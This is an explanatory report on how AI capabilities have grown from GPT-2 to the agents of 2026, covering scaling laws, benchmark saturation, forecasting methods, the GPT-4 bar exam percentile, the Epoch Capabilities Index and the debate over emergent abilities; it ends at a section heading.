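# Rapid growth in AI capabilities since GPT-2, and how policymakers can read it

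## How AI progress is measured and forecast

Language models are computer programs that take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, seldom stayed coherent for longer than a paragraph. By late 2026 the strongest models could finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These models are general-purpose, which means the same trained model can handle many kinds of task, such as translation, programming and questions about tax law, without being rebuilt for each.

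A capability jump is a large gain in what AI systems can do within a few years or less. Governments have to respond to such jumps while the evidence about them is still coming in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma": rules written too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof can leave a society exposed. The severity of the dilemma depends on the quality of measurements and forecasts, which are useful but easy to misread.

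### Training, compute and agents

A model begins as a very long list of numbers with random values. These are its parameters, or weights, and each sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units. Developers feed the network text, broken into tokens (words or parts of words). The network predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. This happens trillions of times. The parameters come to encode whatever helps to predict text, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody entered by hand.

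Pre-training, the first stage, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs, including answers in mathematics or code that a computer can check. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models score higher when they have more computing time per question, so the same model's ability depends partly on how much its user spends.

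Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses a common shortcut for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make the network's prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

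*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* shows that, within a family of similar models, a combined measure of benchmark performance rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute brings about the same gain, which is a good reason to plot compute in powers of ten. The size of that gain differs between families, so compute alone is a poor guide to which of two developers has the better model.

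An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task. The model only produces text. Software around it, called scaffolding, carries out the commands in that text, such as opening a file, running a program or searching for a page, then returns the results and lets the model continue. Better scaffolding can turn an unchanged model into an agent.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and a test suite checks whether the model's code solves them.

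A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%, which is simple but arbitrary. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the best models are still distinguishable, by comparing the gap between the first and fifth highest scores with the gap that chance could produce. The benchmark is saturated if the top models are bunched together near the highest score the test allows. If they are bunched together at 40%, it has only stagnated, and a new technique may separate them again.

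By this bunching measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends on how the researchers adjust for test size. To stop huge tests from dominating, they treat a test of 400 questions as though it had only 20 (the square root). When they used the full number instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category.

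When a test becomes saturated, a harder one replaces it, and scores on the two can't be compared. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no continuous record for plotting a long-term trend.

### Why scores move slowly, then fast, then slowly

If a model improves at a steady pace, its score on a hard benchmark follows an S-curve. At first the model fails nearly every task, and large improvements add only a point or two. The score rises quickly once the model reaches the difficulty level of most of the tasks, then slows again when only the hardest ones are left.

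Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turn this into a formula, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C now stands for the model's capability and D for the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

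Turning the formula around gives a way to undo the S-curve. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), and under this formula they equal α(C − D). Steady progress in capability becomes steady progress in log-odds:

| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

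Every step in the table is the same size in log-odds. In percentage points the smallest is under 3 and the largest is 23.

Small early gains therefore deserve more attention than they usually get. Take three rises:

| Rise in score | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.89 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | −2.20 | −1.99 | 0.20 |

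Raising accuracy from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as raising it from 10% to 20%, since both roughly double the odds of a right answer. It is more than three times as large as going from 10% to 12%, although each adds two percentage points.

Log-odds also have limits. On a 200-question test, scores of 2% and 4% differ by only four correct answers, which could be due to luck. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25% without knowing anything. Errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The formula also assumes that a single number captures a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall number, and several did worse than expected on a benchmark that uses images.

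A benchmark score flattens as it nears 100% because it can go no higher, but the models may be improving as fast as ever. This differs from an epidemic, the example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where the S-curve flattens because the disease runs out of people to infect and the epidemic itself has stopped growing.

### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A forecaster's median date for an event is the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of having happened. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. One outcome can't refute a median date, because the forecaster gave even odds of the event happening before or after it. A fair check uses many forecasts and tests whether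 about half the events happen before their median dates. If nearly all do, the forecaster is underestimating the pace of progress.

People also give median forecasts for quantities, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year, and measuring the errors in log-odds instead of percentage points can change how they compare. The survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The OSWorld miss was much larger in percentage points (12.6 against 7.1), but the two were almost equal in log-odds (0.57 against 0.55). Forecasters did much worse on Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks. They expected 62% and models reached 82%, a miss of 1.03 in log-odds.

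A forecast that gives the probability of an event by a set date is easier to score. The usual measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. The median forecasts were on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions, but the large error on the third made the average slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters' skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored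 because OpenAI dropped that category before the year ended.

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without forming an opinion about any single event. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If that pace continued, the next three years would bring three more gains of that size. They call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Researchers can test an extrapolation without waiting for new results by fitting a curve to older data and checking how well it predicts recent data. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applies this check to six benchmarks before forecasting scores on three tests for agents. Epoch AI tested several candidate curves on data they had not been fitted to and found strong evidence of acceleration in three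 of four measures of capability.

Matching past data is a much weaker test of a forecast, because quite different curves can do it. The evaluation nonprofit METR fits an exponential curve to its measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to the same data and matches it more closely, though with more adjustable numbers, which make a close match easier. Unlike the exponential forecast, the S-curve forecast has a plateau built in unless another breakthrough arrives on the scale of reasoning models. The disagreement is therefore about whether to expect such a breakthrough, which curve-fitting can't settle.

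A causal model uses the things that produce progress, such as spending on chips, to calculate when a milestone will be reached. METR's February 2026 progress report mentions one example, a researcher's model of when AI will do nearly all AI research. Readers can check each input years before the predicted event, but small differences in an input compound. An older Epoch AI calculator used a rate from computer vision research, in which better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the same performance by about 2.5 times each year. Ho and colleagues later estimated a rate of about six times for language models. Over five years, the first rate gives a hundredfold saving and the second nearly eight-thousandfold. Even if the inputs are perfect, the formula that connects them to the outcome may be wrong.

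### What a reported jump can mean

A jump in AI capabilities is usually reported as a higher benchmark score, which often does mean that the model is more capable. The evidence is strongest when a new model beats an old one under identical conditions, on many benchmarks created by different groups.

But a score can also rise because the test, or the way it is run, has changed. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on another agent benchmark, tau-bench, depending on which software interface testers used to reach its model. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark, and scores rose across the board. Forlini's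 *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI changed several published results for its model GPT-6 Astra, some of them upwards, within about a day of announcing it. Leaked questions can also inflate scores, and this is harder to notice. Once a benchmark's answers are in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization.

Running an older model under the new conditions can show whether a change in the test raised the scores. If the older model's score rises too, much of the jump comes from the test. Epoch AI rescored a selection of earlier models after correcting FrontierMath, and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The ranking is therefore still useful for comparing those models, although the old percentages are not directly comparable with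 the new ones.

The remaining possibility is that people began to use an ability that already existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of language models becoming sharply better at adding large numbers once users asked them to work step by step. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to draw out what a trained model can already do. Because better elicitation may raise a model's score, a test shows the least the model can do, and a low score is weak evidence of safety.

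AI use can also surge across a whole economy. The forecasters in the 2025 survey came close on most benchmarks, but they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by nearly half. They expected $16 billion, and Epoch AI put the outcome at $30.4 billion. Revenue is not a clean measure of adoption, because better models surely brought in some of those customers.

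## From GPT-2 to the agents of 2026

Since 2019, language models have improved because developers made them larger, trained them with new methods and found better ways to use what the models had already learned. The GPT series helps separate these causes because OpenAI published what it changed in GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, so outsiders have had to estimate the rest.

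### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. To get pages that people had found worth reading, the researchers took only those that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and rated well. They trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, but it could also answer some questions, and summarise and translate a little, because web text contains examples of these tasks. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

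According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics, such as Brexit, were reasonable. Other samples repeated themselves, switched topic abruptly or described fires burning under water. OpenAI still thought the full model was too easy to misuse for fake news and spam, so it first released only a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages.

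GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the method as much the same as GPT-2's, with a larger model, more text and longer training. The big change was that a user could put a few examples of a task into the prompt (typically 10 to 100), add a new case, and let the model continue the pattern, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this few-shot or in-context learning. Until then, good performance on a particular task had usually required fine-tuning, in which developers collect thousands of labelled examples and adjust the model's parameters on them.

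On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure was a record among models answering from memory, including fine-tuned ones. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100, up from GPT-2's 55. GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic and write short news articles that readers had difficulty telling from those written by people.

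*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this kind of learning as mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that a larger model and more data had been enough to produce it. Several of them correctly expected much larger models to keep improving.

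GPT-3 was still far from expert knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced a benchmark now known as MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

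### Human feedback, ChatGPT and GPT-4

A model that only continues text is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions, as some web pages do. OpenAI addressed this with further training. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the language model produce answers that the separate model rated highly. The company used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and in November 2022 it released a later model to the public as ChatGPT.

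This training made models much easier to use, but it may have added little knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after human-feedback training. Much of what surprised people about ChatGPT was probably already in the underlying model.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and accepted images as well as text. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI puts the compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate that could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

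GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Its score rose from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU, and from 48.1% to 67.0% on a test of short Python programs. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of that benchmark's practice data. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts, human judges preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. But GPT-4 still invented facts. It solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles, and on an English literature exam for school students it scored 2 out of 5, the same as GPT-3.5.

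### The bar exam result

GPT-4's most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, which it placed in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that the legal technology company Casetext and a Stanford research centre, whose collaborators ran the test, called the result "a watershed moment".

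Language models improved quickly on the bar exam. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on a practice exam. They expected a language model to pass that part soon. Three months later, GPT-4 scored about 76%.

The percentile was much less solid. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put GPT-4 near the 68th percentile, a conclusion that the original researchers reject, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez found that the 90th fits a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates. His estimates change a great deal with the comparison group:

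| People compared with GPT-4 | Estimated percentile of its 298 points |
|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly retaking the exam | about 90th |
| July candidates | about 68th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th |

The last two rows are rougher than the others because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and work out its width from published data such as pass rates.

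Martínez also questioned the grading of the essays, which make up half of the exam. Lawyers on the research team had graded them against sample answers from Maryland, without the official grading guide or the training that examiners get. Other lawyers who graded samples blind gave scores at least as high, but they lacked the official guide too. Martínez reproduced the original multiple-choice result almost exactly. He also found that the score depended on the prompt, with 70.9% correct for a bare request and 79.5% for a prompt with worked examples.

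GPT-4's gain remains large after all these corrections. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270, so GPT-4 passed by 28 points, while GPT-3.5 had failed by 57. By Martínez's estimates for first-time candidates, GPT-4 raised the score from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, a gain of 60 percentile points instead of the advertised 80. The headline result did not mean that GPT-4 was better than nine in ten lawyers, since GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of those who passed, and the exam covers little of a lawyer's daily work.

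### Reasoning models and agents

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI also trained these with reinforcement learning, but based the reward on checking answers instead of predicting what people would like. The model tries a mathematics problem or a programming task many times and writes out its working. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, so developers can repeat this on a vast number of problems. Models trained this way learn to split a problem into parts, check their steps and abandon an approach that is failing.

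The same habits are useful in an agent, which has to notice when a command has failed and try something else. OpenAI described its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, as able to chain many tool calls. It could search the web, read the results and search again if they weren't good enough. By April 2026, agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person roughly 17 hours, compared with two seconds for the models of 2019, according to Globaia's summary of METR's measurements. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

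Models also got worse in some respects. When OpenAI tested o3 on questions about people, its accuracy was 59%, up from 47% for o1, but its rate of invented answers also rose, from 16% to 33%. Both rates rose because o3 made more claims overall.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can cover this whole period. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years of use. MMLU lasted somewhat longer, but by April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, slightly above the estimated expert score.

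The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, using the S-curve formula that Ho and colleagues developed. Suppose an old model and a middle one both took an easy test, and the middle one and a new one both took a hard test. The middle model's two results show how much harder the hard test is, so Epoch can place the old and new models on one scale even though they never took the same test. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean "15% better" than 130.

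The table combines Epoch's compute estimates and index scores with MMLU results. The MMLU figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI's, as quoted in Promptfoo's *GPT-4.1 vs GPT-4o*. A dash marks a figure that is missing or too uncertain to list.

| Year | Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 32.4% | – |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 43.9% | – |
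| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0% | 119 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 86.4% | 126 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 85.7% | 129 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | – | 90.2% | 138 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | – | 150 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 162 |

The table understates the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on question-answering data before testing it, while GPT-3 had only five examples in its prompt. The index score for GPT-3.5 comes from an earlier version of the ECI that includes older models with fewer test results, and any score from 104 to 122 is plausible.

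From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, MMLU rose by less than 4 points while the ECI rose by 11. Anyone who followed only MMLU would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

In fact, progress had sped up. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, and the lines matched the data best when they met at April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards.

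The speed-up is more certain than its size or date. Only 17 models had set a record in that period. Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. The plausible size of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its plausible date from March 2023 to August 2024.

Even the latest of those dates falls before the first reasoning models came out, which is odd if they caused the change. The method may explain this, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September 2024 would move the bend to an earlier date. When Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for reasoning models and other models, it found both a one-time jump and a faster trend. With data up to August 2026, it puts the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Ho and colleagues caution that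 real accelerations may be more gradual than any method with a single break assumes.

It is also unclear how far the speed-up extends. The measures that show it draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. This is weak evidence, because the data covers only about a year before reasoning models. The index gives little information about whether progress has sped up in work such as teaching or management.

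### Compute, algorithms and post-training

The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from scale, as compute rose about 160-fold while the method stayed nearly the same. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, compute only about tripled, yet the index rose by 24 points, so most of that gain must have come from something other than more compute.

Better methods can also produce a stronger model with less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, used less than a quarter of GPT-4's estimated compute and scored 141 on the index, against 126 for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 80.1% on MMLU, nearly double GPT-3's score. As early as 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on question-answering data, scored 48.9% on MMLU and beat GPT-3, which was 16 times larger.

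A rough division of the credit is possible from the yearly rates of about fivefold for compute and, as Ho and colleagues estimated, sixfold for algorithms. Gains follow the logarithm of compute, so compute's share is:

log 5 / (log 5 + log 6) ≈ 0.47

By this estimate, compute contributed 47% and algorithms 53%. Both rates are uncertain, so the evidence supports only "about half each." The sixfold figure is based on the scores of finished models, so it also includes gains from better training data and post-training.

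The best evidence of what post-training does on its own comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built an ordinary model, V3, and a reasoning model, R1, from the same pre-trained base. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more compute in total. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, against 133.1 for V3, a gain of more than a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. Part of that gain requires extra compute each time the model is used, because R1 writes much more text for each question. Two years earlier, a different kind of post-training, based on human feedback, had left GPT-4's exam scores unchanged.

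Training compute has become a poorer guide to ability as a result. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, but it scored 147 to GPT-5's 150.

### The warning of 2023 and what followed

In October 2023, 24 researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, wrote in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that GPT-2 "could not reliably count to ten", and that only four years later AI systems could write software and advise on intellectual topics. They cited no test for the counting claim, and they dropped it from the revised version that *Science* published in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

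Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to slow or stop at the human level. AI had already passed people in narrow fields such as protein folding and strategy games. It also works faster than people, takes in more information and can run as millions of copies. Companies had the money for much larger training runs, and AI was starting to help with AI research. They concluded that governments must take seriously the possibility that generalist AI will outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next", meaning before 2040. They wanted safeguards in place before the largest risks appeared, including commitments by companies to take specific safety measures if their models developed specific dangerous abilities.

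The point about human level is good, but it doesn't settle how fast AI will progress. A shortage of chips, data or money could slow AI at any level of ability. The prediction is also hard to score because it says only that something is possible, not how likely it is.

Events since then have mostly gone in the direction Bengio and colleagues described, though by a somewhat different route. They noted that companies could afford to scale up their latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times "soon", but nearly two years later, Grok 4 had been trained with roughly 24 times GPT-4's compute. Capabilities still rose quickly, largely because of reasoning models, which the researchers had not foreseen.

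The researchers described the AI systems of 2023 as having limited autonomy, and pointed to early experiments in which people connected GPT-4 to web browsers and chemistry tools. By late 2026, agents were finishing day-long software tasks. The researchers had also expected AI to speed up its own development. In November 2026, according to Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, although METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

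The 2023 prediction has begun to come true in mathematics, where models have proved long-open conjectures. It is harder to tell whether the prediction holds across "many critical domains", because the best measurements come from fields where a computer can check the answer.

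## Abilities that appear suddenly, and whether smaller models foretell them

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and little in the smaller models' results suggested that the largest would be able to add. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in each model's prompt, followed by a new one, and gave credit only if the whole answer was right.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
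|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

OpenAI's models with up to 6.7 billion parameters each got fewer than 1% of three-digit sums right. Accuracy rose about ninefold at 13 billion parameters, and more than ninefold again at 175 billion. OpenAI trained no models between those last two sizes, so the table can't show how abruptly accuracy rose between them.

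### Smooth error, uneven abilities

Language models improve much more steadily at predicting the next token, which is what pre-training rewards. Researchers measure this with the loss. They take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take minus its logarithm, and average the result over a large amount of text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. As training compute C grows, the loss L follows a curve known as a scaling law:

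L = aC^(−b) + c

Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to small training runs. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure what name a novelist will pick). Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest of the loss by the same fraction, which is about 11% if b is 0.05. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

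*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) examines the contrast between the smooth curve and the table. It compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. The paper gives three examples, one of which is addition. Another is DeepMind's model Gopher, whose versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. In the third, Google's program-writing models hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% of programs correct when the size doubled.

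Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that companies have good reasons to build and release large models before anyone knows what the models can do. The scaling law makes a large training run a fairly safe investment, because a company can calculate in advance how much better the model will be overall. But the company can't calculate which abilities will come with that improvement, and some may be harmful ones that smaller models lack. They wanted policies that would improve companies' incentives and make large releases safer. They also warned that studies of harm in small models may not apply to large ones.

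### Emergent abilities

By the usual definition, from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Their paper collects eight examples from five families of models. In each, performance stays near chance over a long range of compute, then rises well above chance.

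One of the eight shows how experts can misread the cause of a failure. The benchmark Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion parameters, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM beat chance, which showed that a model could do so without reading in both directions.

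The threshold is not a fixed property of the ability. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower it.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that most of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent. The whole task then succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

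| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a task that requires many correct steps, a model that improves steadily at each step will seem to make no progress for a long time and then master the task. Small tests exaggerate this effect. If a model gets each step right 50% of the time, it has about an 82% chance of answering none of 200 ten-step questions correctly, and so would appear to lack the ability entirely.

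Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A model gets full credit if it assigns the highest probability to the right option and no credit otherwise, so a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth slope. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. In a more direct test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models by choosing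 a harsh enough scoring rule.

Running the p¹⁰ calculation backwards on GPT-3's sums shows roughly how much of the sudden rise scoring explains. If a three-digit sum consists of four equally hard, independent steps, one for each digit of the longest possible answer, the last three scores in the table (0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%) correspond to success rates of 31%, 54% and 95% per step. These rates rise far more gradually than the scores, but they still speed up. Over the fiftyfold increase in model size leading up to the first of these three scores, the rate per step rose only from 20% to 31%. This is only a rough check, because the steps in a real sum are neither equally hard nor independent.

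### Jumps that matter anyway

People often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many settings that matter for policy, the result of interest may be all-or-nothing. Suppose an agent's reliability per step rises smoothly from 80% to 99%. If steps fail independently and one failure ruins the job, its chance of completing a ten-step job rises from about 11% to about 90%.

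Smoother scores can also be poor guides to the strict score. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task in which models unscramble words. The number of wrong tokens barely differed between easy and hard words, and it was only weakly related to how many words a model got entirely right.

Some jumps still appear under smoother scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability placed on the right option. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, and that this held for accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. Snell and colleagues also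 found a jump on MMLU under a probability-based score, and another on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, and in models' internal representations, during single training runs.

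Behaviour can also change in kind while the score improves smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested whether models of increasing size could name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave almost no probability to the right names. Larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell steadily as model size increased.

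Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about arithmetic and many similar tasks, but their explanation doesn't cover every case. It also explains the sharpness of the jumps better than their unpredictability, and the unpredictability matters more to governments. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve on six BIG-Bench tasks while accuracy was still flat, but this didn't tell them when accuracy would rise sharply.

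### Forecasts from smaller models

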